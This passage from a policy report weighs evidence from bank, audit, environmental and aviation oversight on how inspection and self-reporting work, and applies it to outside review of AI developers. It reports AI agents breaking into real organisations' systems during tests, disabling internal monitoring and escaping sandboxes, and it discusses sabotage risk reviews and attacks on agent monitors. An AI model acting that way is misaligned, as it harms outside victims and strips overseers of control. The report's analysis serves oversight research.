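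The PCAOB found deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, so the access had some use. But it often finds high deficiency rates on a first visit, so the result doesn't prove that auditors had become careless without inspections. Researchers could probably use the forecast study's methods to find out whether Chinese companies' managers have since learned more about their own businesses, which is still an open question.

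For AI, the lesson is that a penalty's effect depends on its size and direction, since a $500,000 settlement failed but the loss of a market worked. Britain's AI Security Institute could not threaten Anthropic with such a loss when the company withheld a model from the institute's voluntary testing.

### Strict and lenient examiners at the same banks

The US banking system offers a better test of strictness. Under a policy dating from 1994, state and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, switching every 12 or 18 months. The schedule does not depend on the bank's health. Both examiners can read the files, and both use the same rules and rating system, so access stays constant while the examiner changes.

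Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used examinations from 1996 to 2010 to compare each bank with itself. Federal examiners were much tougher:

| Change in a bank's rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap was largest for the quality of management, where examiners have most room for judgement.

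Banks also reported more overdue loans, more capital and lower profits after a federal examination than after a state one. The effects were small, at around 3% to 5% of a bank's normal variation for each additional quarter under a federal examiner. Which agency examines a bank doesn't affect whether its borrowers pay, so the extra overdue loans probably already existed and the bank had recorded them late or not at all. Lending grew at the same rate under both kinds of examiner, so strictness did not noticeably reduce credit.

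Some of the changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. A bank that starts admitting to bad loans because stricter examiners are coming already knows, or can easily find out, which loans are bad. This supports the view that examinations mostly make banks' reporting more honest rather than improve managers' knowledge.

The bank result is also relevant to the worry, set out in the worked example on fines, that strict enforcement leads firms to look for fewer problems. Among banks, stricter enforcement increased the number of problems on file. But a bank can't avoid finding out whether a borrower has paid, whereas an AI developer can decide not to run a test. The reassuring result therefore applies better to automatic logs than to optional tests.

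The study does not fully separate the effect of penalties from the effect of better examination. State agencies often had less money and fewer skilled staff, so federal examiners may have found more problems as well as punished more. But Agarwal and colleagues found that state regulators were more lenient when the local economy was weak, and that local unemployment explained more of their leniency than any other factor examined. This suggests that state regulators were sometimes unwilling to act on problems they could see. The study found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

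Leniency seems to have led to financial losses. States with more lenient regulators had more bank failures, and failed banks' assets sold there at larger discounts. When the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger, the bank was 40% more likely to become severely distressed later. Local conditions could have caused both the leniency and the distress, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of examiners.

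California may face the same temptation, because the developers it regulates employ many of its residents and pay a lot of tax. Its lawsuit against OpenAI suggests it can resist, at least after a public incident.

### Open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

When Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, its regulator had already documented many of its weaknesses. The bank's assets had grown from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, largely from technology companies' deposits. Most of this money was above the deposit insurance limit, and the bank had put much of it into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

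The Federal Reserve (2023) reported in April that the bank had 31 unaddressed supervisory warnings when it failed, triple the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings to it since 2019. These are the ones that bear most closely on the failure:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Examiners notice weaknesses in how the bank handles interest rate risk, but at first issue no formal finding |
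| November 2021 | Examiners issue six findings on liquidity, including the design of stress tests and the plan for emergency funding |
| May 2022 | They issue findings on the board, internal audit and risk management |
| November 2022 | They issue a formal finding on interest rate models and plan to lower the bank's rating |
| 8 March 2023 | The bank announces a sale of securities and a plan to raise capital |
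| 9 March 2023 | Depositors withdraw more than $40 billion, and managers expect to lose another $100 billion the next day |

The examiners had access and told the bank about serious problems 16 months before it failed. Some of its managers already knew. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, the bank failed its own liquidity stress tests and then changed its assumptions in ways that reduced the measured risk. It also changed its assumptions about interest-rate risk to similar effect. Directors knew less because managers did not give the full board adequate information.

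At least some of the people who could have used the information received it, but they preferred short-term profit. An inspector could have pressed them to act on it, and the Federal Reserve had ample legal power to do so.

The supervisors were slow to use that power. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion, although no formal policy required this. In 2021 the supervisors told the bank to expect a formal agreement about its information technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Between 2016 and 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

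Enforcement had lost credibility. Regulators still had the legal power to punish, but bankers and examiners could both see that punishment had become less likely. The Federal Reserve Board did not catch the problem in its own quality checks. In 2022 it gave its highest rating to the San Francisco team that supervised large banks.

Supervisors also misjudged what they saw, so lack of enforcement is only part of the explanation. They rated the bank's management satisfactory and its liquidity strong from 2017 to 2021. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners had focused on the wrong things, so tougher supervision alone would not be a remedy. The 31 open findings partly support this. Thirteen concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, and enforcing those more strictly would not have saved the bank. Six concerned liquidity and only one concerned interest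 rates.

Michael Barr, who oversaw the review, also had a stake in its conclusions, since he is the governor quoted earlier in favour of strong supervision. According to the Federal Reserve, however, the people who carried it out had not supervised the bank. A failed bank is also an unrepresentative case. Similar banks had about ten open findings each and most of them survived, so an open finding is usually a poor predictor of failure. The reviewers concede that higher requirements might not have prevented this bank's failure.

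Even with these reservations, more access probably would not have helped much. An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position, with a long list of accurate findings and no deadline for the developer to act on them. As drafted, the FRONTIER Act penalizes denying access but not failing to make repairs.

### What publicity does to regulators

Publicity might push hesitant regulators to act. Before 1989, American bank regulators generally kept their enforcement orders secret. A law passed that year, after a wave of savings and loan failures, required them to publish the orders. Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, found that regulators issued more orders and intervened sooner after the change.

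Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* gives figures from an earlier version. A bank with many bad assets was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as one with few before the change, and 1.75 times as likely afterwards. Regulators were 40% more likely to act, and acted 31% faster, in counties with more newspapers per person. The newspaper comparison helps separate the effect of publicity from that of the banking crisis of the same years, because the crisis did not depend on how many newspapers a county had.

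Publicity also had drawbacks. The average order became 46% longer, harder to read and more full of standard phrases, so a bank's managers may have learned less from it. Regulators also relied more on public signals. Officials at an AI agency might similarly respond quickly to an incident in the news and ignore a more worrying one they had found in a confidential log, which would waste much of the benefit of access.

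Depositors withdrew uninsured money from banks that received published orders. Those banks failed nearly nine months sooner than banks with secret orders, even though their capital had improved. Faster failure isn't always bad, since the weak thrifts in the Little Rock district stayed open far too long. But some of these banks might have recovered if their orders had stayed secret. A public finding against an AI developer is less likely to cause it to fail quickly, because customers who leave don't withdraw its capital.

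Enforcement can also change without any public decision. CLS Blue Sky Blog calculates a 1 in 14,000 chance that luck alone produced the Big Four's improved inspection results between 2024 and 2025. Softer inspections could still explain the improvement.

### When advice and reputation are enough

Inspectors don't always need penalties. Where a repair pays for itself, as it may with many workplace hazards, good advice should be enough.

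Companies sometimes choose to pay for closer scrutiny. *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure* reports that companies that chose a Big 4 auditor or paid higher audit fees issued more forecasts, and that investors reacted more strongly to those forecasts. The link was strongest in countries with weaker investor protection. This is the best evidence for the optimistic view of voluntary AI evaluation, which is that a developer can gain by inviting a credible outside evaluator where the law gives customers little reassurance. However, companies that are already honest may be the ones that choose demanding auditors, and the companies that most need inspection are the least likely to invite it.

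Concern for reputation and the risk of lawsuits can also make firms act on findings, and neither pressure is imposed by the regulator. Chen and Conaway found that investors reacted well when the foreign auditors of American multinationals received clean inspection reports, and badly when those auditors failed to fix weaknesses in their quality controls. The University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) describes research showing that published deficiencies lead to more lawsuits against an auditor when an event such as a client's bankruptcy gives investors grounds to sue.

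However, neither consequence would exist without a regulator. Investors learn that an auditor hasn't fixed a weakness only because the PCAOB can inspect the auditor and publish its criticism. A private evaluator who needs the company's permission to enter or to publish can't threaten to do the same. Lawsuits also depend on a court.

Auditors seem to have responded to inspectors' criticism only in audits that could be inspected. The PCAOB inspects audits of public companies but not private ones. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Accuracy of Accounting Estimates?*, the study in which banks' loan-loss estimates became more cautious and less accurate, found no response to the criticism in audits of private companies. If auditors had believed the inspectors had taught them a better method, they would presumably have used it for all their clients.

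In that case the private banks were probably better off, since the inspectors' influence made estimates worse. Strong enforcement makes a firm do what the inspector wants, which helps only if the inspector is right. AI inspectors will often be unsure whether a test is adequate or a safeguard works. It makes sense to punish a developer heavily for shutting inspectors out or falsifying a log, since those are easy to judge, and to allow more argument over technical repairs, as long as there is a deadline.

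Neither advice nor concern for reputation is likely to be enough when only a company's own staff use a model. If the model sometimes evades monitoring, fixing it may delay valuable research, and nobody outside can tell whether the company has fixed it.

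## Do staff still write problems down? Evidence from self-reporting programmes

Managers and inspectors can learn from safety records only if staff write problems down. An engineer who finds that a monitoring system was off for a week can log the failure, mention it to a colleague or quietly switch the system back on. If an outsider will read the log and the company may suffer for it, the engineer has one more reason not to log the failure.

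The best evidence on whether staff still write problems down comes from programmes that offer lighter penalties to companies that report their own violations. Companies seem to report more violations when inspectors are watching, which is reassuring given the theory that firms avoid finding out about their own problems. It is much harder to observe what their employees write down.

### Polluters that turn themselves in

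Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy, adopted in December 1995, a company that finds, reports and fixes its own violation can avoid the punitive part of the fine. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) lists nine conditions for full relief. Among other things, the company must find the problem through an audit or similar check that no law requires, report it within 21 days and before hearing of an inspection, and normally fix it within 60 days. The policy excludes repeats of recent violations and any violation that caused serious harm.

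The company still has to pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule. Suppose a factory saved $50,000 by not sampling its waste, and the punitive part of the fine would be $200,000. If the EPA catches the violation, the factory pays $250,000. If the factory reports the violation itself and meets all nine conditions, it pays $50,000. If it reports a violation it found by chance rather than through an audit, it gets only 75% off the punitive part and pays $100,000.

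The policy is therefore most attractive for violations that saved the company very little. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed up to 1999 with those that regulators had detected. More than 90% of the disclosures concerned reporting and record-keeping. Pfaff and Sanchirico speculate that some companies used minor confessions as "red herrings" to distract regulators from bigger problems. An AI regulator with a similar policy might receive many disclosures about late paperwork but very few about models that evade monitoring.

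Short and Toffel, in *Turning Themselves In*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if an EPA initiative had singled them out for scrutiny. Larger facilities disclosed more too. Stafford found that hazardous waste sites were also more likely to disclose violations if inspectors visited them often.

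These sites may have had more to report, since inspectors tend to go where they expect problems. Another study, from 2006, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased companies' use of the policy. On balance, the evidence suggests that inspections prompt self-reporting, but none of it comes from randomly assigned inspections.

A company that discloses a violation may also get fewer inspections. Stafford found that disclosure reduced a site's chance of a later inspection, and that sites with poor records benefited most. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found nearly the reverse under the Clean Air Act. Regulators gave an "inspection holiday" to disclosers with clean records but did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of those with bad ones. Both results could be right, because they concern different laws. But if Stafford's pattern is the common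 one, the worst polluters can lower their chance of inspection by disclosing a minor violation.

It is uncertain whether companies that report their own violations go on to perform better. Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but only if their records were already clean. The version they published in 2011 reports that facilities that disclosed violations improved their compliance and environmental performance. But in another study of 178 chemical plants, those that used the self-disclosure policy had much the same later emissions as those that didn't, and formal enforcement was the best predictor of a reduction. Short and Toffel's 2010 research helps to reconcile these results. It found that companies were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves if regulators watched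 them closely and had not directly threatened them into making it.

Besides the audit privileges described earlier, some states offered immunity, which cancels or reduces the penalty. Short and Toffel found some evidence that immunity encouraged disclosure but none that privilege did. This counts against hiding an AI developer's test reports from regulators to encourage honesty. However, a privilege could lead companies to audit more without disclosing more, which disclosure data would not show. Research on emissions suggests that some state protections reduced toxic pollution by encouraging audits, while others weakened the incentive to avoid pollution so much that it rose.

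The disclosure figures all cover only what companies told the government. A factory whose staff logged 40 problems and one whose staff logged four might both have reported two.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early on the way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots about the confusing approach, but other airlines didn't hear of it. On 1 December a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

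The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which can't punish them, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of a mistake or hazard.
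2. NASA's analysts read it and may phone the reporter with questions.
3. They send back the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and remove identifying details from the rest.
4. NASA warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards and adds anonymous reports to a public database.

The FAA can't use the report against the person who sent it. It may still learn of the mistake from another source, such as radar, and record a violation. But it won't impose a fine or suspension if the stamped strip shows that the person reported within 10 days. This protection does not cover deliberate acts, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the past five years. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with names attached.

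NASA does not tell an airline which of its pilots reported a mistake, so the airline may not be able to follow it up. Many airlines therefore run a second programme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which employees report to a committee of representatives from the airline, the FAA and usually the union. The committee can recommend retraining or a repair. If it accepts a report, the FAA and the airline normally do not punish the employee. It rejects reports involving crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety. An AI developer would probably learn more from a programme like this than from one like NASA's, because the people who can fix the problem hear about it.

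NASA has received about two million reports, so people will describe their own mistakes to a reader they trust. Nobody knows how many of those reports depended on the legal protection, because the FAA has never withdrawn it from a random group of pilots. Distrust of the FAA's own programme in 1975 suggests that the protection matters, but that is only one episode. NASA warns that the number of reports does not show how often hazards occur. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft and training have also improved, so it is unclear how much reporting contributed.

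AI engineers, unlike pilots, have no licence that a regulator could take away. They are more likely to fear a manager's anger over a delayed launch, so a regulator's promise not to punish staff who report problems wouldn't be enough to reassure them. Their employer would have to make the same promise, as airlines do.

### Confidential files at banks

Banks get a different kind of protection, through limits on who else can see what their regulators see. An examination report belongs to the agency that wrote it, and a bank generally can't publish its rating or show the report to outsiders without permission. Freedom-of-information law exempts examination files. In lawsuits, agencies can usually withhold examiners' opinions but not plain facts, and a judge can order the opinions disclosed for a good enough reason. Since 2006, banks have been able to give their federal regulators privileged lawyer-client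 documents without losing the privilege against anyone else.

Examiners can still punish the bank for what they read. The secrecy protects it from nervous depositors, competitors and people who might sue.

A federal appeals court reasoned in 1992 that supervision depends on a frank and continuous exchange between bankers and examiners. That view is plausible, but it isn't empirical evidence. Confidentiality alone doesn't ensure frankness, since the Little Rock thrifts and Silicon Valley Bank both disguised their weaknesses even though their examination files were confidential.

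The 2006 rule still looks worth copying for AI. Anthropic withholds legally privileged material from METR, and a developer that voluntarily gave an official a privileged account of an incident might have to give it to plaintiffs too. A similar law could remove that risk without reducing any penalty, but it would have to explicitly cover private evaluators to help METR.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

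At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which Balesni was also involved. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times, describes the inquiry that preceded the dismissals. On 1 September, The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on METR's investigation. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set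 their Signal chats with the outside researcher to disappear. OpenAI fired them a week later. All three say they never shared confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of The Information's article.

The two sides agree on very little, judging by that report, by KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and by the researchers' open letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

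| Point | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | A pretext; they had raised safety concerns and worked with outsiders | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once |
| Contact with METR | Korbak was told this was the reason, though it was part of the job | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| Disappearing messages | An ordinary security precaution | Signal was not approved, but using it was not the only reason |
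| An executive's email | Wang had leftover access, opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |
| Effect on colleagues | They are afraid to raise concerns | The company encourages debate and has never fired anyone for raising concerns |

Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. OpenAI said in a statement that it had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes, that it generally keeps employment matters private and that it forgives good-faith mistakes (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). A company can have proper legal reasons for saying no more, but its remaining staff then have to guess which conduct to avoid, and cautious staff will avoid more than they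 need to.

The evidence for a chilling effect is second-hand. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones, but OpenAI disputed this account. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". These fears are reasonable, but the people reporting them are in a dispute with the company.

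The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, although with narrower access than Altman had promised. Staff might still be more guarded when METR arrives.

Researchers could track how many safety concerns staff submit through the anonymous channel that California requires large developers to run. If the number fell at OpenAI after October but not at other developers, that would support the researchers' account. A rise would be ambiguous, because staff who no longer dared to object openly might have switched to the anonymous channel.

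The Signal chats are a problem for inspectors whichever side is right, because they concerned safety work at a frontier developer and some of them no longer exist. If employees conclude that talking to outsiders on the company's systems is dangerous, they may use private channels more or stop talking.

Whistleblower law does little about this. California's protection covers warnings of catastrophic danger made to public authorities. METR is not a public authority, and the most useful records are usually more routine, such as a note that a test crashed halfway through. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi) treats those rules as an early test of whether OpenAI means to follow the letter's recommendations, because it would have expressed support for them either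 way.

### Protecting the report without excusing the problem

California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives company lawyers a new argument for keeping fewer records. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state quoted the company's own findings against it, including an October report by the company that agents had disabled internal monitoring. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state also says that OpenAI admitted to 80 incidents but answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has engaged constructively with the state.

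But complete protection would let managers read about a flaw and leave it unfixed, as in the earlier example of a full audit privilege. It would also stop a court from using a company's logs to test claims about the company. For example, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment.

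In theory, a regulator can reward confession without weakening deterrence. Stafford describes a 1994 result by Kaplow and Shavell that the fine for confessing should equal what the company would expect to pay if it stayed silent. If a company that stays silent has a 40% chance of a $40 million fine, the fine for confessing should be $16 million.

Reducing the fine for companies that confess works less well if the company can also influence what staff write, since a written record may make detection more likely, for instance through a disgruntled employee, as Pfaff and Sanchirico note. Suppose the full fine is $40 million, and the chance of detection is 40% with a written record but only 10% without one. A company with no record expects to pay $4 million, so it would rather have no record than confess and pay $16 million. The regulator has to reduce the fine for confessing to just under $4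 million to make the company want the record. If logs are automatic and the company can't prevent the record, the fine for confessing can go back up to almost $16 million.

Leniency towards companies that report their own violations can also weaken compliance. Stafford's *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* models a regulator that inspects such companies less often. In the model, companies look for, report and repair more accidental violations, but under reasonable conditions they may do this instead of avoiding deliberate ones. An AI developer might promptly report every software fault while deliberately skipping an expensive safeguard.

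Several existing systems try to keep people reporting problems without giving up penalties. Aviation rules protect people who make honest mistakes but not those who act deliberately. The EPA waives the punitive fine but recovers the money the firm saved by not complying and requires it to fix the violation. Banking law keeps the file confidential but lets the examiner act on it. Regulators could also base fines on how they learned of a violation, whether the firm disclosed it and what the firm did to correct it, since these are easier to observe than how hard the firm looked for violations.

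An AI regulator could combine these approaches by protecting engineers who report honest mistakes from punishment by either the regulator or their employer, and by reducing the company's fine only if it repairs the flaw by an agreed date. But it would have to change one of the EPA's conditions. The Audit Policy gives no relief for problems found through legally required checks, so a developer with a legal duty to test would get no reduction in its fine for promptly reporting a bad result.

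## Case reports from AI companies: what outside reviewers changed

In August 2026, Anthropic discovered a break-in by one of its models while preparing files for METR, a nonprofit evaluator. This is the clearest published case of an AI developer learning something it didn't know through outside access to its records.

Other cases from 2025 and 2026 are harder to interpret. METR found a mistake in an Anthropic risk report but still agreed with the report's conclusion. METR also helped reconstruct the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI's staff had seen early signs of trouble long before METR arrived. In every case the company had invited the reviewers, who weren't regulators and had no power to give orders.

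### The transcripts Anthropic's first search missed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents. In each, Claude was supposed to attack a fictional target inside a sealed environment built by an outside firm, Irregular. A configuration mistake had left the environment open to the internet, and Claude broke into a real organisation's systems.

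Until then, Anthropic and Irregular had both believed the environments were sealed. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the first two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. The transcripts had recorded the break-ins, but Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests had finished, as it acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

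Anthropic published its findings on 30 July and said it was discussing an independent review with METR. In August, while assembling transcripts for that review, its staff realised the first search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

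METR had not started its investigation when the fourth incident came to light. At the end of August, Anthropic still described the review as planned. The company therefore discovered the incident just by preparing for the review, which is one way inspection might work in theory. Anthropic might have found the missing transcripts eventually without METR, but it had already published the result of its first search, so it isn't clear who would have checked again.

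OpenAI deserves more of the credit than METR because OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to the first three incidents. A regulator might therefore improve what other developers know by sharing one developer's incident reports with them, without inspecting their files. NASA similarly warns airlines about hazards that pilots have reported.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July, it thought they were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation. By September, it attributed the behaviour to two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude explained away evidence that its surroundings were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task.

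The July account had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. For the later account, researchers restarted the models at various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was on the real internet, it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's statements.

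The new diagnosis matters because a badly configured test needs a different network setting, while a reckless model needs different training. Anthropic has since added pre-release tests for both faults. Its earlier tests had not led it to expect behaviour this serious.

METR's findings can't explain the revision, because METR had not yet reported them. The UK AI Security Institute may have had some influence. On 4 August, it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration mistake could not explain the actions. Anthropic may also have expected METR to read the same transcripts and reach a harsher verdict, or Anthropic's researchers may have had more time.

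The agreement Anthropic signed with METR is fairly broad. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the relevant tests that those tests could no longer rule much out. The main remaining evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to the report, none thought so.

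METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how much that summary left out. METR obtained the survey questions and some details of how Anthropic had handled the answers. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%.

Five of the 16 employees had initially given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no. An accurate summary would have said that 15 employees put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and that one didn't directly answer.

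Contacting only people who gave worrying answers can also bias the result. Suppose one in five employees had misread the question, whichever way they answered. That would be one of the five high answers and about two of the 11 low ones. Checking everyone would leave six high answers (5 − 1 + 2), while checking only the high answers would leave four (5 − 1). METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, and it rated the issue as minor.

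METR objected more strongly to the lack of a lower answer and to the reliance on employees' judgement. Its earlier research had found that software developers were poor at judging how AI affected their own work. METR also thought AI could greatly speed up research, and so create much of the danger, without replacing every researcher.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported this conclusion, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. If METR had seen only the Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic's managers therefore seem to have reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence.

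METR wrote two versions of the review, one covering the Risk Report as it stood and one assuming that Anthropic would make the corrections METR expected. METR recommends the first version to readers, but comparing the two gives a rough measure of what the review changed. The first version contains nine objections, five of them significant. The expected corrections address two of the nine, one significant and one minor. Anthropic would make clear that one employee had never directly answered, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. Both corrections make the record more accurate, but the other seven objections would have required a better survey or argument.

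The review also came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on 25 March and published on 8 May, when the model had been public for months. The review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

The confidentiality agreement allowed Anthropic to veto publication, but it did not do so and redacted nothing. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been easy to notice. This modest protection may be part of the reason an unflattering review came out.

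### When the company informs the reviewer

METR had already criticised the survey in March, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. That report covered the risk that Opus 4.6 would deliberately undermine Anthropic's work or contribute to a later catastrophe. METR doubted that a small survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. Anthropic had issued both reports before METR published either review, so the repeated criticism doesn't mean that Anthropic ignored the first review.

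In the March review, information flowed mostly from Anthropic to METR. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers led METR to drop or soften its objections. For example, an automated check of what behavior was rewarded in training had failed for 4% of the training environments. Anthropic explained that its staff had looked at those environments themselves, which partly reassured METR.

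Anthropic also told METR that one of its covert sabotage experiments had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at covert sabotage than the published score suggested. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected problems. Anthropic's researchers already knew about both the failed check and the flawed experiment, so the exchange probably didn't improve their understanding, though it improved METR's and perhaps the public's.

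METR seems to have learned more from asking questions than from reading the five passages Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, and METR thought publishing them would harm Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much. An inspector who had to choose between an unredacted report and a long conversation with the people who wrote it should probably choose the conversation.

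But neither the documents nor the conversations could reveal something that Anthropic itself had missed. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems during a test, and Anthropic still hadn't noticed when METR reviewed the model in March. METR suspected that other misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected, and it was right. It also said that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not used the model for weeks without a major incident. The break-in doesn't refute that argument, because the test lacked the usual safeguards. But it suggests that the absence of known incidents is weak evidence when the company hasn't searched most of its logs.

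METR's first review of this kind, in October 2025, could help researchers separate what an outsider adds from what a good internal auditor would have found. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), the company's assessment of its models, was published alongside two reviews, one internal and one by METR. If researchers compared the reviews, any objection raised in both would count against the claim that Anthropic needed an outsider to find it.

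### Did later reports follow the advice?

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research but was less confident in it, because its best tests were no longer adequate for the models.

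Both changes are in the direction METR's criticism would suggest, but they would also be expected if the models had simply become more capable. Whether Anthropic follows METR's specific recommendations is a better test of METR's influence, because a more cautious rating could have many causes. METR asked Anthropic to offer an answer such as "below 1%" or let employees give any percentage, to survey more people, to use neutral wording and to say how long each participant had used the model. It also suggested tracking early signs of faster progress, such as improvements in the efficiency of algorithms. If the next survey had all these features, that would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

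The August report also disclosed that Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that the company hadn't noticed earlier. The gap led Anthropic to revise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on those weapons, and a review of one chapter can easily make a whole report look more thoroughly checked than it is.

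METR published its review of the August report's misalignment section on 20 October and its review of the automated research section on 5 November, 67 and 83 days after the report came out. On 22 September, before either review, it had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic plans a Risk Report every three to six months, so the next is due by about mid-February 2027. It would be the first to benefit from both reviews.

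The Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's separate oversight body, could make outside review more regular. It can request an external review of a Risk Report, but Zvi Mowshowitz noted in August, in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, that it had not done so, and he said it should next time at the latest. If the trust requested a review, someone with authority over the company would at least be waiting for the results.

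Managers may learn more when outsiders attack their company's defences than when outsiders review its arguments. According to METR's list of publications, two three-week exercises attacked the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and both found new vulnerabilities. A company can repair a known vulnerability, but if it learns only that its survey was weak, it may still not know whether its model is dangerous. However, these exercises were live tests, and reading files might not have revealed the same problems.

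### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the attack

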